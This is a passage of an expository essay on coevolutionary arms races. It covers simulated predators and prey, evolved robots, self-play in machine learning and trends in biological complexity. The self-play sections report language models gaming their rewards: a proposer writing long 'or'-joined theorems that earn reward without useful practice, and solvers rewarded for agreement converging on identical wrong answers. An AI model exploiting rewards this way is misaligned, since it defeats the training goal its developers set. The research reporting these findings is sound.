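In all 30 runs, predators tended to have a narrower view when prey swarmed more densely. This correlation does not prove that every run cycled, since a single change from scattered to swarming prey could also produce it. Separate tests support the individual steps of the cycle. In earlier experiments with fixed views, prey evolved to swarm when predators saw 120 degrees or more, but not when they saw 60 degrees or less. Predators with a wider view also caught more prey when the prey were scattered.

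A wide view is no more complex than a narrow one, because the model stores either as a single number. That may also be why the predators' adaptations did not accumulate. Zaman's parasites could add a new function and keep the old one, so their hosts could not safely return to an earlier form. Olson's predators had to give up a wide view to get a narrow one, so each adaptation to swarms undid the last adaptation to scattered prey.

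The two models also differ in how selection works. Olson and colleagues scored predators by how many prey they caught and how quickly, and prey by how long they survived. The prey did not have to find food, and the 50 prey in each test were identical and shared one score. Swarming could therefore evolve by helping the group, whereas in many real herds each animal would gain by letting others take the risk.

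Wagner's prey, by contrast, had many possible responses to predators, and each organism had to feed itself as well as escape. With so many options, they may have been able to keep improving for a long time without returning to an old strategy.

Olson and colleagues suggest that a more complex eye could end the cycle in their simulation. An eye that is sharp in the centre and coarse at the edges, like those of many real predators, could let a predator search widely and still follow a single animal through a swarm. The simulated predators could not evolve one because all parts of their eye had to change together.

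## Evolved robots: rediscovering old strategies, and how to prevent it

Olson's simulated predators kept returning to a field of view that their ancestors had abandoned. Researchers who evolve robots ran into the same problem in the 1990s. They had hoped that predator and prey robots would train each other, because each species faces a harder task as the other improves, without anyone having to design the tasks. Cycles defeat this purpose because the robots keep rediscovering what their ancestors could already do.

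In 1995, while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced a thorough time-shift test. They saved the best individual of every generation, pitted it against the best opponent of every earlier generation, and plotted the results on a grid, where steady progress should appear as a smooth gradient and a regular cycle as diagonal bands.

### A predator with a camera and a faster prey

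In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano asked whether arms races arise in such experiments. They mostly simulated Khepera robots, small wheeled machines, in a walled arena 47 centimetres square. The predator had a camera. The prey could move twice as fast, but its sensors reached only 3 to 4 centimetres and had blind spots at the rear. A simple neural network turned each robot's sensor readings into wheel speeds, and evolution adjusted the network's settings. Each population had 100 robots, which competed against the best opponents of the previous ten generations. A predator scored a point if it touched the prey before time ran out. Otherwise, the prey scored.

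After 100 generations, Nolfi and Floreano tested the best robots of each generation against the best opponents of all generations, including later ones. Average performance over ten runs did not improve. Even in the best run, periods of improvement ended in sudden drops.

The robots cycled through strategies much as Simione and Nolfi describe in their four-strategy cycle. Predators that chased did well against prey that waited by a wall. The prey then switched to racing around the arena, where a slower predator had little chance of catching them. Predators responded by staying in roughly the same area and attacking only when a prey robot came into a favourable position. Prey that stayed still were safe from these predators, so prey went back to waiting and predators went back to chasing. In the best run, the prey started racing around at generation 21, stopped after 15 generations, and resumed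 at generations 58 and 98.

Some prey combined the two strategies. They circled slowly until they sensed a predator and then fled. This could in principle beat both kinds of predator, but the prey often failed to notice one approaching from behind. Nolfi and Floreano therefore gave the prey a camera with a wide view. With no other change to the method, both species improved over the 100 generations. The prey had probably been switching strategies because their poor senses left them little room to refine the one they had.

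Another experiment gives stronger evidence that coevolution can achieve things ordinary evolution cannot. Nolfi and Floreano put both robots in an arena with 13 obstacles and let each sense a lamp on the other. They took the best prey from each of ten coevolutionary runs and tried to evolve new predators from scratch against it alone. In eight of the ten attempts, the new predators caught it less than 15 per cent of the time. The coevolved predators managed at least 25 per cent in nine of the ten runs. Predators that start from scratch almost never catch an expert, so nearly all score zero and selection has almost no differences to act on. Coevolved predators avoided this problem because they started against easier prey.

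In *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada also ran the basic contest on physical robots, powered through cables from a rotating bar. Efficient chasing and escaping evolved within a few generations, and then the same kinds of strategy repeatedly appeared and disappeared, so the cycles are not just an artifact of the simulator.

### Cycles that might be drift

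Plots of time-shift tests on robots rarely match either of Cliff and Miller's ideal patterns. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found 22 such plots in the literature. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten showed an irregular patchwork, which some researchers had taken as evidence of cycling. None had regular diagonal bands.

Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players of rock-paper-scissors to find out what a patchwork means. When a player's genes were its chances of choosing each move, the populations cycled about every 40 generations and the plot had clear bands. When the genes encoded a small program that responded to the opponent's moves, the populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot became a patchwork. Cartlidge and Bullock then switched selection off, so that the programs changed at random, and the plot was again a patchwork.

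A patchwork is therefore evidence against steady progress, but either a cycle or random change could produce it. Nolfi and Floreano strengthened their case for cycling by also watching the robots and explaining why each strategy beat the last. However, they sorted the behaviour into types by eye, and the predators' strategies weren't sharply distinct.

### When one side always wins

Coevolution can also break down because one side becomes too good. If every predator catches every prey, the best prey scores no higher than the worst, and the same is true of the predators. Selection then stops in both populations. Cartlidge and Bullock call this disengagement in *Caring versus Sharing*.

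The loss of selection in robot experiments resembles the mismatches between garter snakes and newts, but it can do more damage. A snake that has escaped the arms race still needs working muscles and eyes to survive. In many robot experiments, the contest is the only source of selection, so once selection stops, random mutations gradually ruin whatever the robots had evolved.

Cartlidge and Bullock demonstrated this with two populations of strings, called hosts and parasites. Each string had 100 binary digits, all 0 at the start, and the string with more 1s won each contest. A mutated digit became a 1 three-quarters of the time in parasites but only half the time in hosts. In one run, this advantage put the parasites so far ahead that the populations stayed disengaged for about 250 generations. Both lost many of their 1s as they drifted towards the levels that mutation alone would produce,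 75 per cent in parasites and 50 per cent in hosts.

Their remedy is to favour parasites that sometimes lose. If a parasite wins x times as often as the best parasite, its fitness is

2x/λ − x²/λ²,

which is highest when x equals λ. With λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins three-quarters as often as the best one has a fitness of 1, while the best one has a fitness of only 0.89. Some hosts therefore keep winning, and selection can still tell good hosts from bad. When Cartlidge and Bullock used this rule from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout the run and both kept a high number of 1s. Lower values of λ tended to make them stagnate, because the parasites no longer pushed the hosts hard enough.

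Disengagement need not be permanent, because the losing side may still find a response, as phage λ did.

### Archives of past champions

Zaman's experiments with digital parasites suggest that cycles depend on forgetting. In 1997 Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed preventing forgetting with a "hall of fame", an archive of the best individual from every generation for use as an opponent.

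Nolfi and Floreano drew each robot's ten opponents at random from an archive of all previous generations. In the original set-up, where prey had no camera, performance against opponents from the whole run now rose steadily. These robots also tended to beat robots that had evolved without the archive, though by less than the steady rise had suggested. When the prey had cameras, the archive again helped robots beat opponents from earlier generations of their own run, but robots that had evolved without it tended to win direct contests between the two groups.

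In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon take this as a warning not to mistake historical progress for global progress, and recommend testing against opponents from separate runs.

An archive can hold progress back because old opponents come to outnumber new ones. At generation 100, only about one in ten opponents drawn from the archive comes from the last ten generations, and at generation 1,000 only one in a hundred. Most of a robot's score then depends on opponents that are no longer evolving. The archive may also contain little variety, and the robots then specialize in beating it.

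Stefano Nolfi and Paolo Pagliuca tested two improvements in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*. One is a selected archive of up to 25,000 champions. When the archive is full, it discards a champion if another one in the archive does at least as well against opponents from every period of the run. The other is to evolve ten populations of each species in parallel, with one shared archive. Separate populations are likely to find different strategies, so the archive becomes more varied.

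### Discarding opportunists

The generalist algorithm of Simione and Nolfi works without an archive. Instead, it looks for opportunistic changes, which help against some opponents but hurt against others, and discards them. There are 80 predators and 80 prey. When the predators are evolving, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Sort the prey into ten groups according to which predators they do well against, and take the best prey from each group.
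2. Choose the predators that do best against each of these ten prey.
3. For 100 generations, let each chosen predator produce one mutated offspring per generation, which replaces its parent if it does at least as well against the ten prey.
4. Test the ten evolved predators and the 80 original ones against all 80 prey, with more weight on success against strong prey, and keep the best 80.

After 500 generations the two species swap roles, so each evolves while the other stands still.

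Suppose a predator scores 0.5 against each of the 80 prey. Its descendant evolves a trick that raises its score to 0.9 against the ten chosen prey but lowers it to 0.4 against the other 70. Natural selection would favour the trick if those ten were the only prey. Against all 80, however, the descendant averages about 0.46 (ignoring the weights), so it ranks below its ancestor.

Simione and Nolfi ran this algorithm five times, for 150,000 generations each, in a simulated arena 3 metres square. A prey's score was the fraction of a 100-second trial that it survived, and the predator's score was the remainder. Predators from the end of the run scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. This means they took about 75 seconds on average to catch recent prey and about 40 seconds to catch the older prey, counting escapes as 100 seconds. Prey also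 did better against older predators than against recent ones.

To look for global progress, Simione and Nolfi tested robots from every period against opponents from generation 150,000. Performance rose significantly until about generation 80,000 in predators and 120,000 in prey. They also ran a plain algorithm, which tested all robots against all 80 current opponents and held none back. These robots kept improving against their current opponents throughout, but neither species made historical progress and, apart from one isolated result for prey, neither made global progress.

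The comparison is good evidence that the generalist algorithm can prevent a stall, but it doesn't fully explain how. A robot can stay in the population of 80 as long as it ranks high enough, so the population may also act as a small archive of older strategies. A simplified version that kept the filter but dropped the grouping and the weights still produced long-term progress. Its robots did worse than the full version's in direct contests, so variety among opponents seems to help too.

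### Improvement without more complexity?

Simione and Nolfi measured complexity by how much a robot's movement changes from moment to moment:

c = Σ(|v_t − v_(t−1)| + |w_t − w_(t−1)|)/(2s),

where v is its forward or backward speed, w is its turning speed, t is the time step and s is the number of steps. A predator that drives in a steady circle scores close to zero. One that keeps reversing to block the prey's escape scores much higher.

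Complexity rose significantly in both species up to about generation 90,000 with the generalist algorithm, but did not change significantly with the plain one. Under the generalist algorithm, then, the two species became more complex by this measure as well as better. This is evidence that coevolution can raise complexity, though only with help from the filter.

Prey continued to make global progress until about generation 120,000, roughly 30,000 generations after complexity had stopped rising. This looks like the improvement without added complexity that Wagner and colleagues saw in Avida. However, prey from generation 120,000 were significantly better than prey from generation 70,000 and earlier, which does not show that they improved after complexity stopped rising around generation 90,000. In the simplified version, complexity kept rising and prey kept making global progress until generation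 110,000. With only five runs, the 30,000-generation gap could easily be due to chance.

The measure is also narrow. A robot that jerked about at random would score higher than one that followed a smooth path to cut off its opponent. Simione and Nolfi acknowledge that the measure isn't general, but consider it suitable for short trials with robots that have few ways to move. If complexity means the number of parts, it could not rise, because every robot had the same body and a neural network with ten internal neurons.

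### Four remedies compared

In their 2025 study, Nolfi and Pagliuca compared the simple archive, the selected archive, the shared archive and a new version of the generalist algorithm. They ran each method ten times. Each run lasted 75 billion evaluation steps, enough for 75 million full-length trials, so no method had more computing than another.

With all four methods, later robots usually did better than earlier ones, even against opponents from generations later than their own. But only the generalist algorithm produced improvement in every phase of the run. With the other three, the robots sometimes got worse for a while, although less often than they got better. This explains why the abstract can say both that all four methods lead to global progress in the long term and that only the generalist algorithm can produce global progress during evolution, which seem to contradict each other.

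Nolfi and Pagliuca then took the best predator and the best prey from every run and tested all 40 predators against all 40 prey:

| Method | Average score of predators | Average score of prey |
|---|---|---|
| Simple archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Selected archive | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Shared archive, ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Robots from the generalist algorithm were significantly better than those from the other three methods, and they more often had the useful ability to drive both forwards and backwards as the situation required. Because all four methods were meant to prevent the rediscovery of old strategies, the study shows which one works best in this contest, but not whether the robots needed one. Nolfi and Pagliuca also leave open whether progress would continue without limit, as open-endedness requires.

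Even the best robots had odd weaknesses. When one generally effective predator from the generalist algorithm met a prey robot that moved back and forth, it spun harmlessly on the spot. Nolfi and Floreano had seen something similar in 1998. In most of their set-ups, they could quickly evolve a simple specialist to beat a champion that had beaten many opponents.

Nolfi and Floreano concluded that some contests may have no strategy that works against everything. If so, the best a population can do is switch to whatever beats its current opponents, so cycling isn't a failure of the method. Individuals that can switch during their own lifetimes would do better still. Cycling might therefore favour the evolution of learning, although Nolfi and Floreano did not test this in those experiments.

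*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) lists intransitivity, Red Queen cycling and disengagement (which it calls detachment) as obstacles to stable coevolution. Its method scores each individual partly against a long-lasting "marker" opponent, which the algorithm replaces only when certain conditions are met. The method worked well in simple coordination games, but in a 1,000-strategy version of rock-paper-scissors it brought the players only about 4 per cent closer to the balanced mixture of moves that no opponent can exploit.

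### What nature does not provide

Natural selection has no archive, because a type that has died out everywhere no longer exerts any selection. Foxes today don't have to catch the hares of a million years ago, so they can lose the ability to do so without penalty. Something like an archive can arise if old types survive somewhere and return, or if enemies keep their old abilities, as Zaman's parasites did.

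Nature also has no equivalent of the generalist filter. A hare with a trick that works only against the local foxes leaves more young, even if the same trick would get it killed in the next valley. Prey are tested more broadly, as they would be by the filter, when they face several kinds of predator or predators that move between places.

Simione and Nolfi set the predators' top speed at 85 per cent of the prey's so that neither species would always win. No one balances contests this way in nature, either. Cartlidge and Bullock compare their remedy to the way natural parasites often evolve to do less harm because they need their hosts alive. But a parasite benefits from sparing its own host, whereas a snake gains nothing by letting some newts escape so that the species keeps evolving.

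Nature is much richer than an empty arena, though, and Nolfi and Floreano suggested that this should make cycles less likely. A robot that has learned to avoid obstacles needs that skill whatever its opponents do, so it can't abandon the skill when it changes strategy. When they evolved robots in five different arenas, some runs did show lasting improvement, but average performance rose only slightly, and only for the first 20 generations. Simione and Nolfi later added one obstacle to their arena and found no effect on progress with any of their algorithms. That obstacle was a single cylinder, which is far simpler than a forest, so these experiments leave open how much a natural environment would help.

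## Self-play in machine learning: convergence, cycling and continued gains

In self-play, an artificial agent trains against itself, its past versions or related agents. Past versions are available because a computer can store every opponent a program has faced, which natural selection cannot do. In 1959, Arthur Samuel described a checkers program that learned this way. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from self-play alone and became stronger than any human player.

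Training for StarCraft II, a real-time war game, required a wider range of opponents. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt to one another, describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar trained in a league. Its main agents played against their own past versions, which kept them from forgetting what they had learned, and against "exploiters" trained to find their weaknesses.

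Bowen Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand. Each step added a new skill, so hide-and-seek is a better candidate for rising complexity than hares evolving longer legs. But the teams may soon run out of new skills to learn, because their world has only a few kinds of object.

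### Skill and style

Self-play works well in Go and badly in rock-paper-scissors. David Balduzzi and colleagues explained the difference in 2019 by splitting games into two parts. The transitive part reflects skill, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The cyclic part works like rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3 points, and A and C draw. If we rate each player by their average margin against all three players, counting a match against themselves as a draw, the ratings are 1, 0 and −1. If only skill mattered, A would beat B by 1, B would beat C by 1, and A would beat C by 2. Subtracting these margins from the actual ones leaves A beating B by 2, B beating C by 2, and C beating A by 2, which is a pure cycle.

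In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people enjoy have few ways to play extremely well, few ways to lose to everyone, and many mediocre styles that beat one another in cycles. If height represents skill and width represents the variety of styles, such a game has the shape of a spinning top.

They also proved that many games contain very long cycles, because the players can exchange information through their moves before the result is settled. Each strategy is given a number, which its player signals in the opening moves. Once both players know each other's numbers, they win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table, which can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies, and Go for at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Nobody would play like this, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary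 players fall into long cycles.

Czarnecki and colleagues then sampled strategies for nine real games and simulated learning among them. They started with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size nearly all converged on the best strategy in the sample. In an artificial game with only a cyclic part, no population was large enough to prevent cycling, while a population of one was enough to avoid it in a purely transitive game.

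*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same spinning-top shape in records of human games from two chess sites. A population of 50 gave good coverage of the styles at any skill level.

A large and varied population can therefore prevent cycling in such games, but play then converges instead of improving forever. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a perfect player cannot improve. There is little reason to assume that hunting has the same shape, because people choose games that reward practice, and predator-prey contests were not chosen that way. Czarnecki and colleagues found a different shape in Blotto, a game from economics in which two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields. The better the Blotto players were, the more strategies they had to mix.

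### Programs that fight for memory

Core War, a programming game from 1984, allows a much wider range of strategies than an arena with two robots. Short programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, and the last one running wins. The memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and the warriors take turns executing instructions. Nothing separates code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code or its own. If it places a stop instruction where an opponent's process is about to run, that process dies. Some human-written warriors scatter these "bombs" through memory, while others copy themselves to many places or search for the opponent before attacking.

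Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to evolve new warriors. Random changes to such code usually break it. They therefore gave the model GPT-4.1 mini a short manual of the programming language and an existing warrior, and told it to make changes that might improve the warrior. The procedure was:

1. Start with one warrior.
2. Evolve a second warrior that does as well as possible against the first.
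3. Evolve a third against the first two, with all of them in the same memory, and continue in this way against a growing list of past champions.

The surviving warriors share the points for each time step. If two warriors both last to the end, each scores 1. If one kills the other halfway through, the winner scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5.

Within each round, Kumar and colleagues sorted warriors into a grid by how many processes they started and how much memory they used. A new warrior competed only with the current occupant of its cell. Unusual warriors could therefore survive even if they performed poorly, and later changes might improve them. When they replaced the grid with a single cell, evolution produced worse warriors, especially in later rounds.

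The first experiment ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these, 283 lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but the average evolved warrior defeated or tied with only 27.9 per cent of them. Each had adapted to one opponent, and most of what it had gained was useless against others. Evolution still improved the warriors considerably, since those the model wrote from scratch defeated only 1.7 per cent on average.

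Kumar and colleagues then carried out 96 multi-round runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. They tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors, almost none of which had been used in the champions' evolution. Champions from later rounds defeated or tied with a larger share of these warriors, which is good evidence of something close to global progress. One evolved warrior defeated 80 per cent of the human-written ones.

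The champions of different runs also became more alike in behaviour, measured by their scores against each of the 317 opponents, though their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, such as the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. We would also expect this if Core War were shaped like a spinning top, with many specialist styles at lower skill levels and fewer ways to be good against everyone.

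The convergence was weak, however, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs. It followed a logarithmic curve, so each further step of the same size takes several times as many rounds as the one before, and full convergence would take an enormous number.

### Why the pressure fades

Within each run, behaviour changed less and less from round to round. This is partly a result of the method, because old opponents come to outnumber new ones, as in the archives of past robots. The newest champion makes up half of the opposition in round 2 but only a tenth in round 10. The task therefore changes less each time, and a warrior that did well in the last round needs less adjustment for the next. But this doesn't explain why separate runs, which began with different opponents, became more alike.

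Kumar and colleagues also tried shorter histories, in which new warriors faced only the most recent champions. With a history of one, the entire opposition changes every round. The champions still improved against human-written warriors at every history length, but rock-paper-scissors cycles among three champions were 77 per cent rarer with a history of ten than with a history of one.

A long list of opponents therefore greatly reduced cycling, but generalists could evolve without one. This may be because every round began with all the earlier champions as raw material for new warriors, so new warriors could still build on strategies that had disappeared from the opposition.

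It is unclear whether the warriors became more complex. They could in principle perform any computation, but Kumar and colleagues limited them to 100 instructions and did not track their complexity over the rounds. The best warriors tended to run many processes and use little memory, but running more copies of a process adds no new kind of part. One evolved warrior combined copying itself with bombing, which makes it more complex if we count strategies, but this is only one example, and the full history covered just ten past champions.

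### A chase written in code

In the earlier *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had a language model, GPT-4o, write programs to play both sides of a pursuit game. The pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply, while the evader can turn at will. The model kept writing new programs until each side had 250.

A language model can change a player far more in one step than an ordinary mutation can. It might replace a pursuer that drives in circles with one that predicts the evader's path, or one that searches through possible future moves. Such large changes could move players away from the mutual local optimum that Dawkins and Krebs described, where no small change helps either side.

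Dharna and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which programs to keep and build on. One refined a single player on each side, another selected only for new strategies, and a third selected for strategies that were both new and good. In a control version, the model wrote new players without being given the old ones' results. The best pursuers from every version were at least as good as the human-written ones, and the differences among the versions' best players were not statistically significant.

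The control's success suggests that competition did little to improve the pursuers. Dharna and colleagues think the model's training data may already have included good solutions from textbooks and public code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what coevolution can achieve, but it does show how varied the strategies can be.

The two sides also needed different amounts of complexity. The best pursuers planned their path with elaborate search methods, but the best evaders used simple rules, such as estimating where the pursuer was heading and moving away from that point. If this is common, an arms race could make one side much more complex while the other stays simple.

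### Models that set their own problems

In another form of self-play, one copy of a language model, the proposer, sets problems and another, the solver, tries to solve them. The proposer receives a higher reward when the solver struggles, so the problems should become harder as the solver improves. No human has to write the problems, and in principle the process could continue forever.

In practice, improvement through self-play often stops early. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites systems that peaked early and then declined. It also cites one in which the proposer tended to set trivial problems, such as predicting the output of a program that returns its input unchanged. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, reports that smaller models often converge within a few rounds.

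Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied a much longer process of 200 rounds. Their solver tried to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For each theorem that the solver hadn't proved, the proposer wrote a related one meant to be easier. The proposer's reward was 1 − s, where s was the share of the solver's eight attempts at the new theorem that succeeded. The reward was zero if the solver never proved the new theorem or if it was among the easiest 30 per cent. Without the first exception, the proposer could have earned the most by setting impossible problems, from which the solver would learn nothing.

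This reward alone did not keep the problems useful. After about 4 million attempts at proofs, the proposer began to write long theorems that joined several statements with "or". Eventually, more than 80 per cent of its theorems had this form, compared with less than 10 per cent of the original ones, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Measured by length, the proposer's theorems had become much more complex. The solver proved many of them, but this practice didn't help with the original theorems.

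Bailey and colleagues prevented this by having a third copy of the model score each theorem for clarity and relevance. In fewer than 80 rounds, the solver passed the estimated ceiling of ordinary training on the original theorems. By the end, it had proved more of them than a model almost a hundred times its size could prove with four attempts at each.

They also tried a proposer that never changed. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote and had little left to practise on. The solver still did better than with no proposer, but worse than with one that kept learning. Zaman and colleagues found the same order with digital hosts, which became more complex with a fixed mixture of parasites than with none, and most complex when the parasites could evolve.

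The estimated ceilings need some care. Bailey and colleagues fitted the share of theorems proved with the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B),

where C is the number of attempts, R₀ is the starting share, and M and B set when and how quickly the share rises. As C grows, R approaches A. A curve of this form always levels off, and a solver can't prove more than all of a fixed list of theorems. The data can therefore help to estimate where the plateau is, but not whether there is one. The estimate was 67.1 per cent with the third model and 65.5 per cent without it. This is a small difference, given that leaving out random halves of the data changed the estimated ceiling by about 1.1 per cent.

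### Collapse and exhaustion

Self-play can also make a model worse than when it started. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a solver to predict the output of programs written by a proposer. In some runs, a filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Some solvers earned rewards for correct answers, and others for agreement among their own 16 answers to the same problem. The table gives the final share of correct predictions in runs where the proposer's reward depended on the true answers.

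| Filter | What the solver earned rewards for | Python programs | Programs in a simple artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Correct answers | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Off | Correct answers | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |

A solver rewarded for agreement among its answers can get the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer 16 times. Every answer then receives the same reward, so training has no differences to act on. This resembles disengagement in robots, except that the solver appears to perform perfectly.

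Rewards for correct answers failed for another reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote more and more Python programs whose output could vary from one run to the next, so the solver learned little even from the "correct" answer. In the artificial language, where every program has exactly one output, the solver stayed near its starting level.

The filter prevented collapse but not a plateau. When both models earned rewards based on correct answers, the solver learned quickly until about step 160, while the proposer was supplying new problems. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored problems, and stopped improving after about step 440. Late in another filtered run, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's programs were still entering the training set. Loosening the filter to let through 40 per cent of the faulty programs didn't help, and the share of correct predictions fell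 to 0.4 per cent.

For many tasks, such as writing an essay, no computer can check the answer. A third model has to act as judge, and if it never improves, the solver eventually learns everything the judge can reward. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the judge as well. They gave it pairs of answers and assumed which was better based on how the models had produced them. For example, they ranked an answer assembled from solutions to parts of a problem above one written in a single attempt.

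The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the systems it was compared with got worse after two. It also beat them by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them. This is good evidence that an unchanging judge can cause a plateau. But ten rounds are not many, and the judge could learn to judge incorrectly if the assumed order were often wrong.

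Liu and colleagues offer a more general explanation. A model can't learn from problems that are too easy, or from ones so hard that they look like noise to it. If its size is fixed and it trains only on problems it generates itself, it will tend to run out of useful ones. They argue that lasting improvement requires models that grow in capacity and seek outside information.

Mathematics may leave more room for growth. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network. They prove that self-play can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially if the network is well connected and the two models meet certain assumptions. However, few of those theorems may be important. Chen and Li note that proposers tend to produce artificially complex theorems, as Bailey's did.

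### Closed contests and AI progress

Zong and colleagues combined results from many of these systems and found that the gains usually shrink as training continues. They scaled each curve in their graph to its own length and largest gain, so a run of three rounds counts as much as one of 300, and a tiny improvement looks as large as a huge one. They also left out runs that never improved. The graph therefore supports diminishing gains in successful runs, but it doesn't show how high the plateaus are or how often self-play fails.

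AI progress could continue even if every one of these systems eventually stalled. The experiments mostly keep the size of the model, the training method and the source of problems fixed, but AI developers can change all three. They can also add computing power and data, or start the same kind of self-play again with a better model. Any of these could raise the plateau, just as muscle that needed less energy could restart escalation between foxes and hares.

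## Long-term trends in complexity in life and in artificial worlds

Life on Earth has been evolving for about four billion years, far longer than any experiment. *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* recounts that many twentieth-century biologists were confident that evolution increases complexity. The most complex organisms alive today have more kinds of cells and organs than anything that lived three billion years ago. But bacteria are still here, and the most complex organisms could have become more complex without arms races, or even without any general tendency towards complexity.

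### The drunkard's walk

Stephen Jay Gould compared the history of complexity to a drunk staggering beside a wall. The drunk has no preferred direction, but he cannot pass through the wall, so he tends to end up further from it. In evolution, the wall is the minimum complexity an organism needs to live.

Suppose every lineage starts at this floor, with a complexity of zero, and takes random steps of one unit. Steps up and down are equally likely, except that a lineage at zero can only go up. After n steps, the average complexity is about √(2n/π), which is 8 after 100 steps and 80 after 10,000. After 10,000 steps, the most complex of a thousand such lineages would have passed 300, while about eight would be back at zero.

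In 1994 the palaeontologist Daniel McShea called this kind of rise a passive trend, but in a driven trend most lineages tend to become more complex, however complex they already are. If each step had a 55 per cent chance of going up, the average after 10,000 steps would be about 1,000, and even the simplest of a thousand lineages would be at nearly 700.

Selection can still act during a passive trend. One lineage might gain a sense organ because it helps against predators, while another loses its eyes in a cave. The overall trend is passive as long as gains and losses balance among lineages away from the minimum complexity. Arms races could therefore explain many increases in particular lineages even if life as a whole had no tendency to become more complex.

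### Telling the two trends apart

McShea proposed three tests:

- If the minimum rises along with the average, the trend is probably driven. In a passive trend, some lineages stay near the floor.
- If descendants are more complex than their ancestors more often than they are simpler, the trend is probably driven. The comparison should leave out lineages near the floor, which have little room to become simpler.
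- If a few species are much more complex than the rest, the distribution has a long tail, or skew. A floor can produce this in the whole group, but not in a subgroup that lives far above it. Skew in such subgroups therefore suggests a driven trend.

By the first test, the trend in complexity across life as a whole looks passive, since very simple organisms are still common. This isn't conclusive, because a few lineages could stay simple while most others tended to become more complex.

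Horses were once a textbook case of steady growth in body size, but comparing only the earliest and latest members of a group can be misleading. For their first 35 million years, horses stayed between about 10 and 50 kilograms. After that, some lineages grew, some stayed the same size and some shrank. If the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had been the only survivor, paleontologists would hardly have seen a trend towards large size in the same fossils.

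Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, applied the second and third tests to the backbones of 1,136 living species. Their main measures score a backbone higher when its regions have similar numbers of vertebrae. On one of these measures, a long-nosed armadillo with 7 neck, 9 chest and 5 lower-back vertebrae scores 0.97, while a two-toed sloth with 6, 23 and 3 scores 0.69, despite having more vertebrae.

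Increases in complexity outnumbered decreases and were larger on average, which suggests a driven trend. But skew within the major groups accounted for only about 25 to 32 per cent of the total skew, so Li and colleagues concluded that the trend was mainly passive, with a driven component. The only comparably broad study they knew of that had found a driven trend was of crustacean limbs. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* reports another driven trend, in bacterial genomes.

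The mammal result depends on estimates of ancestors from living species, and such estimates are least reliable when there is a trend. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* reached a different result using fossils of early mammals and their forerunners. A model in which the complexity of the backbone shifted from one favoured level to another fitted better than a random walk or a steady push. Complexity can therefore rise in a few large steps, for reasons that differ from step to step.

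None of these tests shows whether predators contributed to the increases. An evenly divided backbone might help an animal swim or run whether or not it had predators.

### Complexity from accidents

McShea and Brandon argue that we should expect complexity to rise even without selection. By complexity they mean only how many kinds of parts an organism has, or how much its parts differ, whether or not the differences are useful. Their example is a new fence with identical pickets. Pollen stains one, a passing animal chips the paint on another, and a third rots at the bottom. The pickets become more and more different, although no force is making the fence complex.

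Inherited accidents should also make the parts of an organism more different from one another. McShea and Brandon call this tendency the zero-force evolutionary law. Its special form is that diversity and complexity increase on average when no selection, other force or constraint acts on them. Its general form is that the tendency is always present, but selection and constraints can strengthen or overcome it. On this view, the main puzzle is why organisms are not more complex.

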